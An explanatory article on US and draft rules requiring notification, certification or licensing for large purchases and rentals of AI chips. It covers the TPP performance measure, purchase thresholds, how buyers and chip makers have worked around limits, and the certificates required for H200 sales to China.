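# Notification and objection rules for large purchases of AI computing power

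## How AI computing power is bought and what a notification rule does

Notification and objection rules for AI computing power are laws, bills and draft agreements that require a party to a large purchase of AI chips, or of time on them, to notify somebody else before the deal goes through. The notified party, which may be a government agency, a legislature, the importing country or another state, then has a fixed time to object. Similar rules have required US administrations to notify Congress of major arms sales since the mid-1970s, as *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) recounts. Notification rules for AI chips are newer, and most current US controls on the chips instead require the seller to hold a licence before a sale is lawful. It is still unsettled whether notification schemes limit what anyone buys or only leave a record of it.

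### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and the chip is fast because it does many of these calculations at once. The usual reference point is the H100, which the US company NVIDIA released in 2022. It has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 700 watts. The H200, released in 2024, has the same processor with more and faster memory.

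Training a large model takes many chips. Server makers commonly mount eight in a server, and an eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank study of chip exports. Operators wire servers together into a cluster, which can work on a single job as if it were one machine. A cluster can contain hundreds of thousands of chips, according to NVIDIA's annual report of February 2026. Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s in June 2025, by IFP's count. A data centre is the building that houses the servers and their power supply, cooling and network links.

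Phones also contain AI processors, but according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they are unlikely to be useful for training the most powerful models, which need chips with very fast connections between them. A rule about large purchases can therefore ignore billions of small devices.

### From the designer to the user

A chip usually passes through several firms before anyone uses it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the stages. Companies such as NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom design the chips, and factories mostly in Asia make them. Server makers such as Supermicro, Hewlett Packard and Dell build them into servers and racks. Assembly is by far the hardest stage to trace, because a rack holds thousands of other parts and the plants are spread across Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico.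 Distributors and system integrators sell and install the equipment, data-centre operators run it, and customers rent time on it.

A few firms dominate some steps in the supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, finds that one firm supplies about 86 percent of AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does roughly 90 percent of the advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. The three largest cloud companies hold 63 percent of their market. Requiring chip designers to file notifications would therefore cover most of the world's supply with only a handful of filers, but designers are the furthest in the chain from the user.

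NVIDIA reported that three direct customers together accounted for 54 percent of its revenue in the three months to April 2026. Direct customers include distributors and server makers, as well as cloud companies and AI developers. NVIDIA estimates its revenue from the indirect customers who buy through them, using purchase orders, product specifications and other sources. It assigns revenue to countries by where the direct customer has its headquarters, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. It also estimates that one AI company accounted for a "meaningful amount" of revenue by buying cloud services from NVIDIA's customers. A list of chip sales would include the cloud companies' orders but not the AI company that buys their services.

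For this reason "acquisition" has to cover more than buying. Without any new sale by the maker, a chip's owner can ship it on to a third country (a "reexport" in US law) or hand it to another company in the same country (an "in-country transfer"). A customer can also rent chips where they are and use them over a network, and may then rent that capacity out to others, as *Compute at Scale* (2023) notes. The US government extended its controls to large rentals in November 2026. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the main target as companies in China and other restricted countries that rent US-made computing power from data centres in third countries. Under the same rule, chips already installed abroad can need new permission if the operator starts serving such a company, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access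 to Advanced Computing* (2026).

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes duties for companies that provide computing power to others, and would extend them to large owners who use all of their computing power themselves. Otherwise, a technology company could avoid the duties by labelling its use internal.

### Putting a size on an order

A rule for large purchases needs a unit. Counting chips will not do, since a new chip may do the work of several old ones. The US unit is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on AI chips (BIS for short), defines as:

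TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so a speed figure alone would depend on which format the maker chose to advertise. Multiplying by bit length corrects for that. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both come to 4,800 TPP. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts.

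For the H100, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers set to zero, and the footnote to the datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) gives half as much without it. BIS counts only the figure without sparsity:

3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The datasheet counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so the 1,979 figure already includes the formula's factor of 2. The 16-bit figures give the same answer (1,979 ÷ 2 × 16). AMD's rival MI325X performs 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which Tom's Hardware calculates as 20,800 TPP. The size of an order is its aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all its chips. A thousand H100s total about 15.8 million TPP.

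TPP is a rough measure. It leaves out memory, so the H100 and the H200 score the same, although IFP cites NVIDIA's report that the H200 can produce up to twice the output when running large language models. It also overrates chips that are fast at arithmetic on very short numbers. By IFP's figures, NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation GB300 scores 60,000 on 4-bit arithmetic and 40,000 on 8-bit. Its official TPP is the higher score, but IFP found in December 2025 that developers were not yet training models in a way that used the extra 4-bit speed.

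### Four kinds of rule

A government that wants some say over large orders can choose among four instruments. They differ most in what happens if the authority does nothing.

| Rule | What the seller or buyer must do | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Enter the purchase in a record | The sale goes ahead |
| Notification with a right to object | Declare the purchase in advance and wait | Depends on how the rule treats silence |
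| Licence | Apply for permission and receive it | No lawful sale |
| Ban | Nothing would make the sale lawful | No lawful sale |

Real laws mix these kinds of rule. By Khawam's account, the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in January 2026, contains three. An exporter of H200-class chips to China would need a licence. The Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before granting it, and Congress could block the sale in that time. The bill would ban exports of more powerful chips to China outright.

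Notification rules vary considerably but share the same basic parts, which an existing rule illustrates. Since 2023, US regulations have included an exception, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), that lets exporters send certain chips, but not the most powerful data-centre models, to China and other restricted destinations after giving notice. The details here come from the November 2024 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*.

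A threshold determines which transactions the rule covers. Under NAC it depends on the chip's performance and marketing, regardless of how many are ordered, while other schemes base it on the size of the order. In the declaration, the exporter gives the chip's TPP, its performance density (TPP divided by the area of the silicon) and the quantity and value of the planned shipments, which may be estimates of future sales. One notice covers repeated shipments to the same user until they exceed the declared totals. Certification is a signed statement, with evidence, that the deal meets set conditions. NAC requires little certification beyond a data sheet showing how the maker designed and marketed the chip, but exporters of H200s to China must now attest that their customers vet their own users.

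Under NAC, the exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 calendar days to review the notice. The clock stops if government funding lapses, a catastrophe interrupts the government's work, or the filing system fails for several days. A notification rule's default is what happens if the agency doesn't reply. NAC is unusual because its text requires a reply. On day 25, the tracking system shows either a confirmation or a refusal. If BIS objects, the exporter must apply for a licence to proceed, which means a fuller review with no presumption that notice was enough. The last part of a notification rule is checking after delivery whether the chips are at the declared location and whether the declared user is the one using them.

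In guidance issued in December 2023, BIS said it would examine each NAC notice for security concerns, looking at the type of item, the quantity and the end user. It could demand a licence even for a chip that met every technical condition. *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements* (McClafferty and Mince, 2024) is a summary of the guidance by lawyers for their clients.

### What silence does to an order for 5,000 chips

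Of all these parts the default has the most influence on the outcome. An invented case shows why.

A data-centre operator orders 5,000 H200s. They fill 625 eight-chip servers, have an aggregate TPP of about 79 million, and draw about 6.4 megawatts at full load before cooling. The server maker files its notice, naming the operator as end user, and the agency has 30 days to decide. On day 10 an official realises that the operator rents out most of its capacity and asks who the tenants are. The reply comes on day 26 and lists four holding companies. The official needs company records from two other countries to learn who owns them, and day 30 passes without a decision.

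Suppose an agency has 30 days to object to an order, and company records that arrive on day 45 reveal a tenant it would have refused. If the agency's silence counts as approval, the servers can leave the warehouse on day 31. By day 45 the chips are running in another country, and the agency can only try to get them back or cut off the tenant. If silence counts as refusal, the servers are still in the warehouse on day 45. The operator also has a strong reason to send the owners' names at the first request, because it is paying for an empty hall and an unused power connection.

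The default matters more as the workload grows, because it decides every notice the agency doesn't decide in time. With 1,000 notices a year and staff to examine 200, a "silence means yes" rule releases 800 orders that nobody has studied. The serious objection to "silence means no" is that it holds up the same 800 orders, most of them probably harmless, and makes buyers wait because the agency has too few staff. It also brings notification very close to licensing, since under both an order can't proceed until the authority clears it. NAC is close to this stricter default because an exporter needs the confirmation number for the electronic export filing, so the shipment could not properly go ahead if the promised answer didn't come.

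The default matters less where the agency can pause the deadline by asking a question, or where it receives few enough notices to decide them all. A power to undo a sale afterwards would also reduce the default's effect, though recovering several thousand chips from a foreign data centre is much harder than keeping them in a warehouse.

### How to tell a limit from a record

Whether a scheme constrains purchases or only records them is an empirical question. If it only records them, orders above the threshold should have the same sizes, buyers and destinations as they would have had without the scheme, and be delayed by no more than the review period. Objections and withdrawals should be rare. If it constrains purchases, some notified orders should shrink, go to different buyers or disappear, and the buyers the authority worries about should end up with less computing power than similar buyers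 outside the scheme.

Some evidence would be ambiguous. A cluster of orders just under the threshold would prove that buyers had noticed the rule, but not that they were buying fewer chips, since a company could split one order of 5,000 into ten of 500. Purchases could also fall while rentals rose. IFP points out that the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips use much of the same memory and packaging capacity, so when supply is tight, making chips for China reduces production for the United States and its allies. An objection may then change who owns the chips without changing the world's total.

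The number of formal objections is a poor measure of whether a notification scheme restrains sales. A scheme with no objections may approve everything automatically, or it may be strict enough that sellers drop doubtful orders before filing. US arms sales are an example of the second possibility. The State Department consults Congress informally before it gives formal notice. If a senior member of a responsible committee places a hold, the department generally does not send the notice, so a sale stopped this way does not appear among the notified ones.

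## How large a purchase must be to count

No notification scheme covers every sale, so its drafters have to choose a unit for measuring purchases and a threshold. Since 2022, US rules and drafts on AI chips have used six units: the performance of a single chip, the number of chips, aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the speed of a cluster, electrical power, and computing power rented. The same order can be far over a limit set in one unit and under a limit set in another.

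### What each unit measures

The oldest US controls on AI chips set limits for individual chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) put a chip in the most restricted class if it scored at least 4,800 TPP, or at least 1,600 TPP with a performance density of at least 5.92. A per-chip limit suits a government that wants to keep even a few chips from a foreign army, which was the Bureau's reason for its early controls. But it doesn't restrict quantity, so a buyer can order any number of chips that score just below it.

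A chip count is the easiest measure to check in a warehouse, but a fixed threshold exempts more computing power with each generation of hardware. Based on the scores in *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by export lawyers in the National Law Review, a thousand of NVIDIA's newer B300s have a total processing performance (TPP) of 54 million, more than three times that of a thousand H100s. Using aggregate TPP corrects for this, but it doesn't show whether 5,000 chips are in one data center or spread across fifty universities, and the total depends on whose purchases the authority adds up and over what period.

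President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, instead measured the cluster, which is closer to what matters for training a large model. Companies had to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second if its machines were in one data centre and linked by fast connections. But the order didn't specify how many bits the numbers in those operations should have, and an H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The limit was therefore about 50,500 H100s with 8-bit numbers or about 101,000 with 16-bit numbers. An owner could also stay outside the definition by splitting the machines between two buildings.

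Electrical power is hard to hide because somebody has to build the connection. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance telling exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review. About 7,800 H200 chips in eight-chip servers draw that much power, not counting cooling. As chips become more efficient, a data centre can do more computing within 10 megawatts, so this threshold also loosens over time.

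Of these units, only rented computing power covers AI companies that own no chips. It is also the hardest to observe from outside, because tenants change while the hardware stays in place.

### Twelve million TPP, and whose it is

The US rule of November 2026 uses this last unit. Its threshold is "more than 12,000,000" aggregate TPP, and the conversion is simple:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A purchase therefore reaches the threshold at 758 H100s or H200s. By the National Law Review's count, that is 95 eight-chip servers, and the equivalent is 334 B200s or 223 B300s. IFP gives the GB300 a somewhat higher score of 60,000 TPP, which would lower the number to 201 chips. Four complete GB300 racks, with 72 chips each, are enough.

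An exporter needs a licence, whatever the size of the order, when it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, computing power above the 12 million threshold to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Even one extra server needs a licence if the data centre is already above the threshold. An order of 5,000 H200s for a data centre with only German tenants doesn't need one unless another control applies. One such control requires a licence for sales of any size to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to US-headquartered companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists these countries as diversion risks.

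Suppose the operator that ordered 5,000 H200s finds that its four holding-company tenants are Chinese-owned. It can rent them 757 chips, about 15 percent of the hall, before reaching 12 million TPP. BIS also now interprets an older control as applying wherever such a company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. This 50 percent test is stricter than the 12 million TPP threshold only at sites with fewer than about 1,516 H100s. In a hall of 1,000 H100s, for example, a Chinese-owned tenant with 501 of them exceeds half the computing power but has only 7.9 million TPP.

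The law firm WilmerHale's alert *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low". The rule still leaves out a good deal of computing power. The National Law Review concludes that the rule's text doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. The licence requirement also doesn't apply to computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

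#### Adding up linked data centres

BIS adds linked data centres together because an operator could otherwise keep each building under 12 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough for BIS to combine them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the combined sites as a single pooled resource.

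An operator might rent 300 H100s to a Chinese company at each of three sites. Each site provides 4.7 million TPP, well under the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 14.2 million TPP and the operator's suppliers need a licence.

What makes two sites linked is less clear. Large cloud companies let customers move work and copy data between regions, so a worldwide cloud might count as one data centre on a broad reading. Morrison Foerster names the method of aggregation as a key issue for companies to raise before public comments close on 19 January 2027. It also suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese and other covered customers from the rest.

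Law firms also differ on how to add up computing power across tenants. WilmerHale says BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at a site or across linked sites, which suggests one total for all of them. Katten advises operators to track each customer group separately against the 12 million TPP threshold. If two unrelated Chinese tenants have 500 H100s each, a licence is required under the first method, because the total is 15.8 million TPP, but not under the second, which counts 7.9 million for each tenant.

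Even a broad definition of "linked" would not cover capacity rented from unconnected operators. A tenant could rent 700 H100s from each of three operators, for a total of 33 million TPP, while no single operator supplied more than 11.1 million. Training one large model across all three would be awkward, but running a finished model for many users is much easier to divide.

### Allowances and caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

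The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set the most elaborate size limits so far. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, days before leaving office. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in a November 2026 rule, so nobody has seen how the limits would have worked in practice.

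The rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies based in the United States and 18 partners, such as Germany and Japan, could generally buy without a licence if they certified how they would use the chips. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for China and other arms-embargoed countries. Everyone else faced limits on aggregate TPP, which are converted to H100s below.

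| Limit | Aggregate TPP | H100s, about |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment under the small-order allowance that the exporter must report to BIS | more than 3.2 million | 200 |
| Small-order allowance, per buyer per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Approved operator, per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

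Purchases within the small-order allowance needed no licence. Larger purchases needed one and counted against the country's cap, which BIS could double for governments that gave security assurances. Data-centre operators that passed separate vetting had their own, larger allocation outside the country cap.

BIS based the operator allocations on an estimate of how many chips the most advanced models would need. It set them about twelve months, or one generation, behind that estimate and scheduled them to grow eightfold by 2027. The small-order allowance and the country cap were not scheduled to grow.

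The rules would have treated an order of 5,000 H200s, or 79 million TPP, differently in each group of countries. A German buyer would have needed only a certification, which the exporter would not have had to file because filing was required only from 253 million TPP. A buyer in India would have needed a licence, because the order was nearly three times the small-order allowance, and it would have used a tenth of India's cap. An approved operator could have placed eight such orders at once.

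### The draft that counted chips

In early 2026 the Trump administration drafted a worldwide licensing system with tiers based on the number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that installations of up to 1,000 GB300s would fall in the lowest tier and get a simplified review. Larger installations would need clearance before the exporter could apply for a licence. At 200,000 GB300s operated by one company in one country, the host government would have to negotiate with Washington, and the agreement would include investment in American AI infrastructure.

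CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* reports that Reuters saw a document with slightly different thresholds. Under that document, foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need government-to-government assurances, and the United States might require investment or security guarantees for 200,000 or more.

The draft never took effect. A notice that it was under review appeared on 26 February 2026, and the Commerce Department withdrew it on 13 March. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) confirms this, citing the website of the White House budget office, which runs such reviews. An official told reporters that the text was only ever a draft. The rule BIS issued in November has no tiers by chip count.

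The 5,000-chip order would have fallen in the middle tier by either method of counting. It is five times the lower limit if counted chip for chip, but only about 1.3 times if converted by TPP, because 5,000 H200s equal about 1,300 GB300s. The upper limit of 200,000 GB300s is 12 billion TPP on IFP's score, a thousand times the threshold in the November rule.

| Rule or draft | Limit | The order of 5,000 H200s |
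|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10^20 operations per second in one cluster | About a tenth of the limit at 8 bits |
| BIS guidance, May 2025 | 10 megawatts | Under: 6.4 megawatts before cooling |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 (rescinded) | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 2.9 times the limit |
| Draft worldwide rule, 2026 (withdrawn) | 1,000 and 200,000 GB300s | Middle tier |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | 12 million TPP for covered tenants | Over once such tenants have 758 chips |

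### Chips designed to fit under a limit

A published limit on chips is also a specification for the next chip. The first US limits, of October 2022, combined processing speed with the speed of the connection between chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which kept their processing power and had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added performance density, so that makers couldn't replace one large chip with several small ones. It also created a second, lower class of controlled chips. A chip fell into this class with either

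- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplied by 8, that is 2,368 TPP, 32 short of the first test's threshold. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's, so its density is about 2.9, which is also below the second test's threshold. By TPP, the H20 has 15 percent of an H100's processing power. But NVIDIA gave it 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, higher than the H100's, and memory bandwidth often determines how fast a chip can run a finished language model. BIS had not limited memory bandwidth, so NVIDIA could sell a chip that ran finished models well despite being weak for training.

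The AI Diffusion Rule would have partly fixed this for chips exported under the notification procedure (NAC). Exporters would have had to state memory bandwidth, and reviewers would have checked whether it exceeded 1,000 gigabytes per second, a quarter of the H20's figure. In April 2025, when NVIDIA had been selling the H20 for about a year, the US government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, citing the chip's memory and connection bandwidth.

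Aggregate limits are harder to evade by redesigning chips, since a buyer of weaker chips needs more of them to get the same total. But these limits still miss whatever TPP fails to measure. Five thousand H20s have a combined TPP of 11.84 million.

### Splitting an order

Buyers can split an order to stay under a threshold, much as chip makers can design a chip to fall below one. The Diffusion Rule's small-order allowance was designed to resist this. Its limit of 26.9 million TPP applied to everything a buyer received in a calendar year from all sellers together, so dividing an order among ten suppliers would have gained nothing. Distributors could not use the allowance. Each buyer had to certify its running total, and the exporter had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days of shipping.

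Buyers could still get around the limit in two ways. Because the allowance reset each calendar year, a buyer could take 1,699 H100s in December and as many again in January. And because the rule defined the buyer as the entity that owns the chips, three sister companies could split an order of 5,000 H200s into about 1,667 chips each, or 26.4 million TPP, just inside the allowance. The rule counted parents and subsidiaries together for the largest approved operators, and BIS could have closed this gap by doing the same for small buyers.

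BIS had reason to worry about subsidiaries. It cited press reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in countries not covered by the controls to buy chips. Those companies were concealing their nationality, but registering another company can also conceal the size of an order. An order split this way is easier to detect under a rule that requires small sales to be recorded than under one that exempts them, because each certificate leaves an entry that an official could add to the others.

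### Limits that age

A threshold that only exceptional machines exceed in one year may cover ordinary ones a few years later. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before they sent a computer above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to any of about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia, so that other agencies could object. MTOPS was a measure of computing performance, as TPP is now. Business servers soon passed 2,000 MTOPS. The president could raise the threshold, but only after sending Congress a report justifying the change and then waiting, at first for 180 days and later for 60.

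Presidents raised the level to 6,500, then 12,500, then 28,000, and by March 2001 to 85,000 MTOPS. That is more than a fortyfold rise in about three years, or a doubling every seven months. At that pace, the 180-day wait before a new level took effect lasted nearly as long as a doubling. Better technology explains only part of the rise, since the computer industry also lobbied for looser controls and the administration was sympathetic. Still, the level needed constant adjustment, and Congress had written the law's procedure for occasional changes.

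From March 2001, the notification requirement had no practical effect. The notification level now equalled the level above which exporters needed a licence anyway, so no computer required notice alone. Congress had not repealed the statute, and in 2002 the level rose again, to 190,000 MTOPS.

A threshold based on aggregate TPP will become outdated in the same way. Reaching 12 million TPP took 95 servers of H100s but takes only four racks of GB300s, and more routine purchases will exceed any fixed threshold with each generation of chips. The Diffusion Rule's timetable for approved operators was meant to avoid the MTOPS problem by publishing the increases in advance, but it depended on BIS correctly guessing three years of progress.

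### Better algorithms

As chips get faster, a fixed limit on computing power covers more ordinary purchases. Better algorithms create the opposite problem, because developers can do more with computing power below the limit. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, according to the post and a Chinese news report on it, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

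By a rough estimate, 5,000 H200s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in a year and reach 10^26 in about 19 months. At the same percentage of peak speed, the 757 H100s that a Chinese company may rent without crossing the November threshold perform a little under 10^25 in a year. Anthropic's results also depend on research that a company renting chips may not have. Even so, a company could do serious work within a limit of 12 million TPP, and more of it each year.

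Kaplan was arguing against a different measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limiting how well models predict text after their first stage of training. Three successive Claude models scored almost the same on that measure, yet their rating on an index of general capability rose from 130 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 would have reached such a limit before o3, though o3 was more capable. Much of the difference came from later training by trial and error, which the measure doesn't capture.

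Limits on training compute have a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* explains that the first stage of training used to account for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, so its size was a fair guide to capability. Developers now also train models on synthetic data and the outputs of stronger models, and regulators often don't count the computing power this uses. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* raises the concern that a dangerous model might not need extra training compute, which would undercut the limits in the institute's own draft treaty.

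This part of the criticism is weaker when applied to limits on purchases. Generating synthetic data, training by trial and error and running the finished model all require chips, and a rule that counts chips applies however the owner uses them. Efficiency gains are a stronger objection because they reduce the number of chips needed for any of these jobs.

Defenders of compute limits reply that regulators have nothing better to count. Chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, so a government can inventory them in a way it can't inventory ideas, and they are in short supply. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends a modest role for the limits, as a first filter that triggers notification and closer study of a model. It advises regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

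The reply is a good defence of counting chips, but it doesn't justify any particular threshold. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After two years, 757 H100s can do what once took 6,800, and BIS would have to cut its threshold from 12 million to 1.3 million TPP to cover the same capability. That is 84 H100s or 25 B300s, which a university department might buy. A threshold can keep identifying the largest buyers as long as they need more chips than everyone else. But a threshold meant to stop certain buyers from reaching a fixed level of capability has to fall until it covers ordinary customers, and the agency then has far more notices to read.

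## What sellers and buyers must declare and certify

US rules and draft rules since 2023 vary widely in how much information they cover about large purchases of computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports of a large cluster's existence, location and computing power. Under a January 2026 rule, an exporter that wants to sell H200s to China must supply nine sets of statements and evidence, some of which depend on facts only its customer can know. A longer declaration restrains a purchase only if someone can check it and refuse the deal when it is false or incomplete.

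### Reports from cluster owners, 2023 to 2025

Export rules usually put the duty to declare on sellers, but the 2023 order put it on owners. Any company or person that acquired, built or possessed a cluster above the order's limit had to report it to the Commerce Department. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that, among other things, lets the government survey companies in industries important to defence. The order did not let the department refuse or delay a cluster.

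BIS ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed making the reporting permanent that September. Companies would have reported every quarter if they had acquired a cluster above the limit or planned to do so within six months. They would have reported training runs above 10^26 operations on the same schedule. They would have had 30 days to answer any follow-up questions from BIS. Because the reports covered plans, BIS would sometimes have learned of a cluster before the owner installed the chips, but it could not have objected. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to be above the limits.

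President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, and BIS never finalised the proposal. A president had created the cluster reports by order, so the next president could end them the same way. The MTOPS notification rule had the opposite weakness, because only Congress could repeal it.

### The bill that let American customers claim chips

In 2025 the Senate passed a provision, the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence), sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks. It would have let American buyers block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other arms-embargoed countries. The seller would first have had to offer the chips to American buyers, whose orders would have taken priority. If none claimed them, the seller could have applied for an export licence, which would still have been subject to review. In the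 application, the seller would have had to certify that US customers had had the chance to buy the chips, that none was still waiting for chips, and that the foreign buyer was not getting better terms.

The case for the bill depended on chips being scarce. If American companies and universities are waiting for chips, each chip sold to China lengthens their wait, and the seller loses little by selling it at home instead. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest buyers of AI chips, supported the bill and stood to gain from it, since few others could take several thousand chips at short notice.

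NVIDIA replied that it never deprived American customers in order to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. If NVIDIA was right about supply, hardly anyone would have claimed chips, and the main drawback would have been delay. The delay is a more serious problem for foreign buyers, who could not count on an order until every American customer had declined the chips. A US company might also claim chips just to keep them from a Chinese competitor, although it would have to pay for them.

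The Senate attached the bill to its version of the annual defence authorisation act, which it passed in October 2025. Negotiators for the two chambers left it out of the final text in December. The bill would have changed who received the chips without necessarily reducing the number sold, but customers with a reason to look for mistakes would have checked the seller's statement.

### Nine certificates for an H200

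On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security turned the announcement into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X qualifies, with a TPP less than 1 percent below the limit.

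Every sale still needs a licence. BIS used to review applications for these chips under a presumption of denial, meaning that an applicant should expect a refusal. It now decides case by case if the applicant provides the certifications or commits to providing them before export, and otherwise still presumes denial. BIS can therefore approve an order before it receives all the evidence.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial for the same chips, as does anyone who wants to reexport them to China from a third country.

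The nine items fall into seven groups:

| What the exporter provides | What it is meant to prove | Who is in a position to check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the same chips shipped for use in the United States, with specifications and any changes to them | The chip is an ordinary US product | BIS, from the maker's sales records |
| Supply data | No US order waits because of the sale | US customers whose orders are late |
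| Comparison of Chinese and US sales | China gets at most half the US volume | BIS, if it can trace US sales to their users |
| Confirmation that no military, weapons or blacklisted user is involved, even remotely | The chips serve civilian users | BIS and other agencies, from their own information |
| The buyer's customer checks and physical security | The buyer can keep out banned users | An inspector at the site |
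| List of remote users | BIS knows who will rent the chips | Mainly the buyer |
| Laboratory certificate | The chips are no more powerful than declared | The laboratory |

#### The laboratory test

The laboratory certificate is the easiest to trust, because an outsider measures the chips. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there. It can't be controlled by a company from China or another arms-embargoed country, have a financial stake in any party to the sale, or earn anything from the export except its fee. It reviews every shipment, but may test a sample that it chooses itself. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters using that laboratory then lose the easier review until they name a replacement.

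The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its January announcement, reproduced in its *News and Updates*, that the test verifies "performance and security". The regulation lists only processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of the chip's connections, so a laboratory can honestly certify a shipment that is about to go to the wrong buyer.

Because the test takes place in the United States, H200s made in Asia have to enter the country before they can go to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) points out that US tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds rose in parallel with the rule. Chips that enter for testing could therefore be subject to those tariffs.

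#### Putting US orders first

The supply certificate keeps part of the idea behind the GAIN AI bill but gives customers no claim to the chips. An exporter must show that the sale won't delay any existing or new US order for any of its advanced chips, which for NVIDIA include the H200 and the newer Blackwell models. It must also show that the sale won't divert foundry capacity (factory time for making processors) from similar or better chips for US users.

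Some of the certified claims are hard to disprove. The rule allows for "normal lead times", the usual wait between order and delivery, and in a shortage a long wait becomes normal. The diversion test mentions foundries but not memory or packaging, the two inputs that IFP found the H200 and Blackwell share. A memory shortage would therefore count only if it delayed an American order. The customer whose order is late has the best evidence of a delay, but the January rule gives customers no procedure to see or dispute the certificate.

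#### The 50 percent cap

The cap is the only item that directly limits quantity. The exporter must supply evidence that:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

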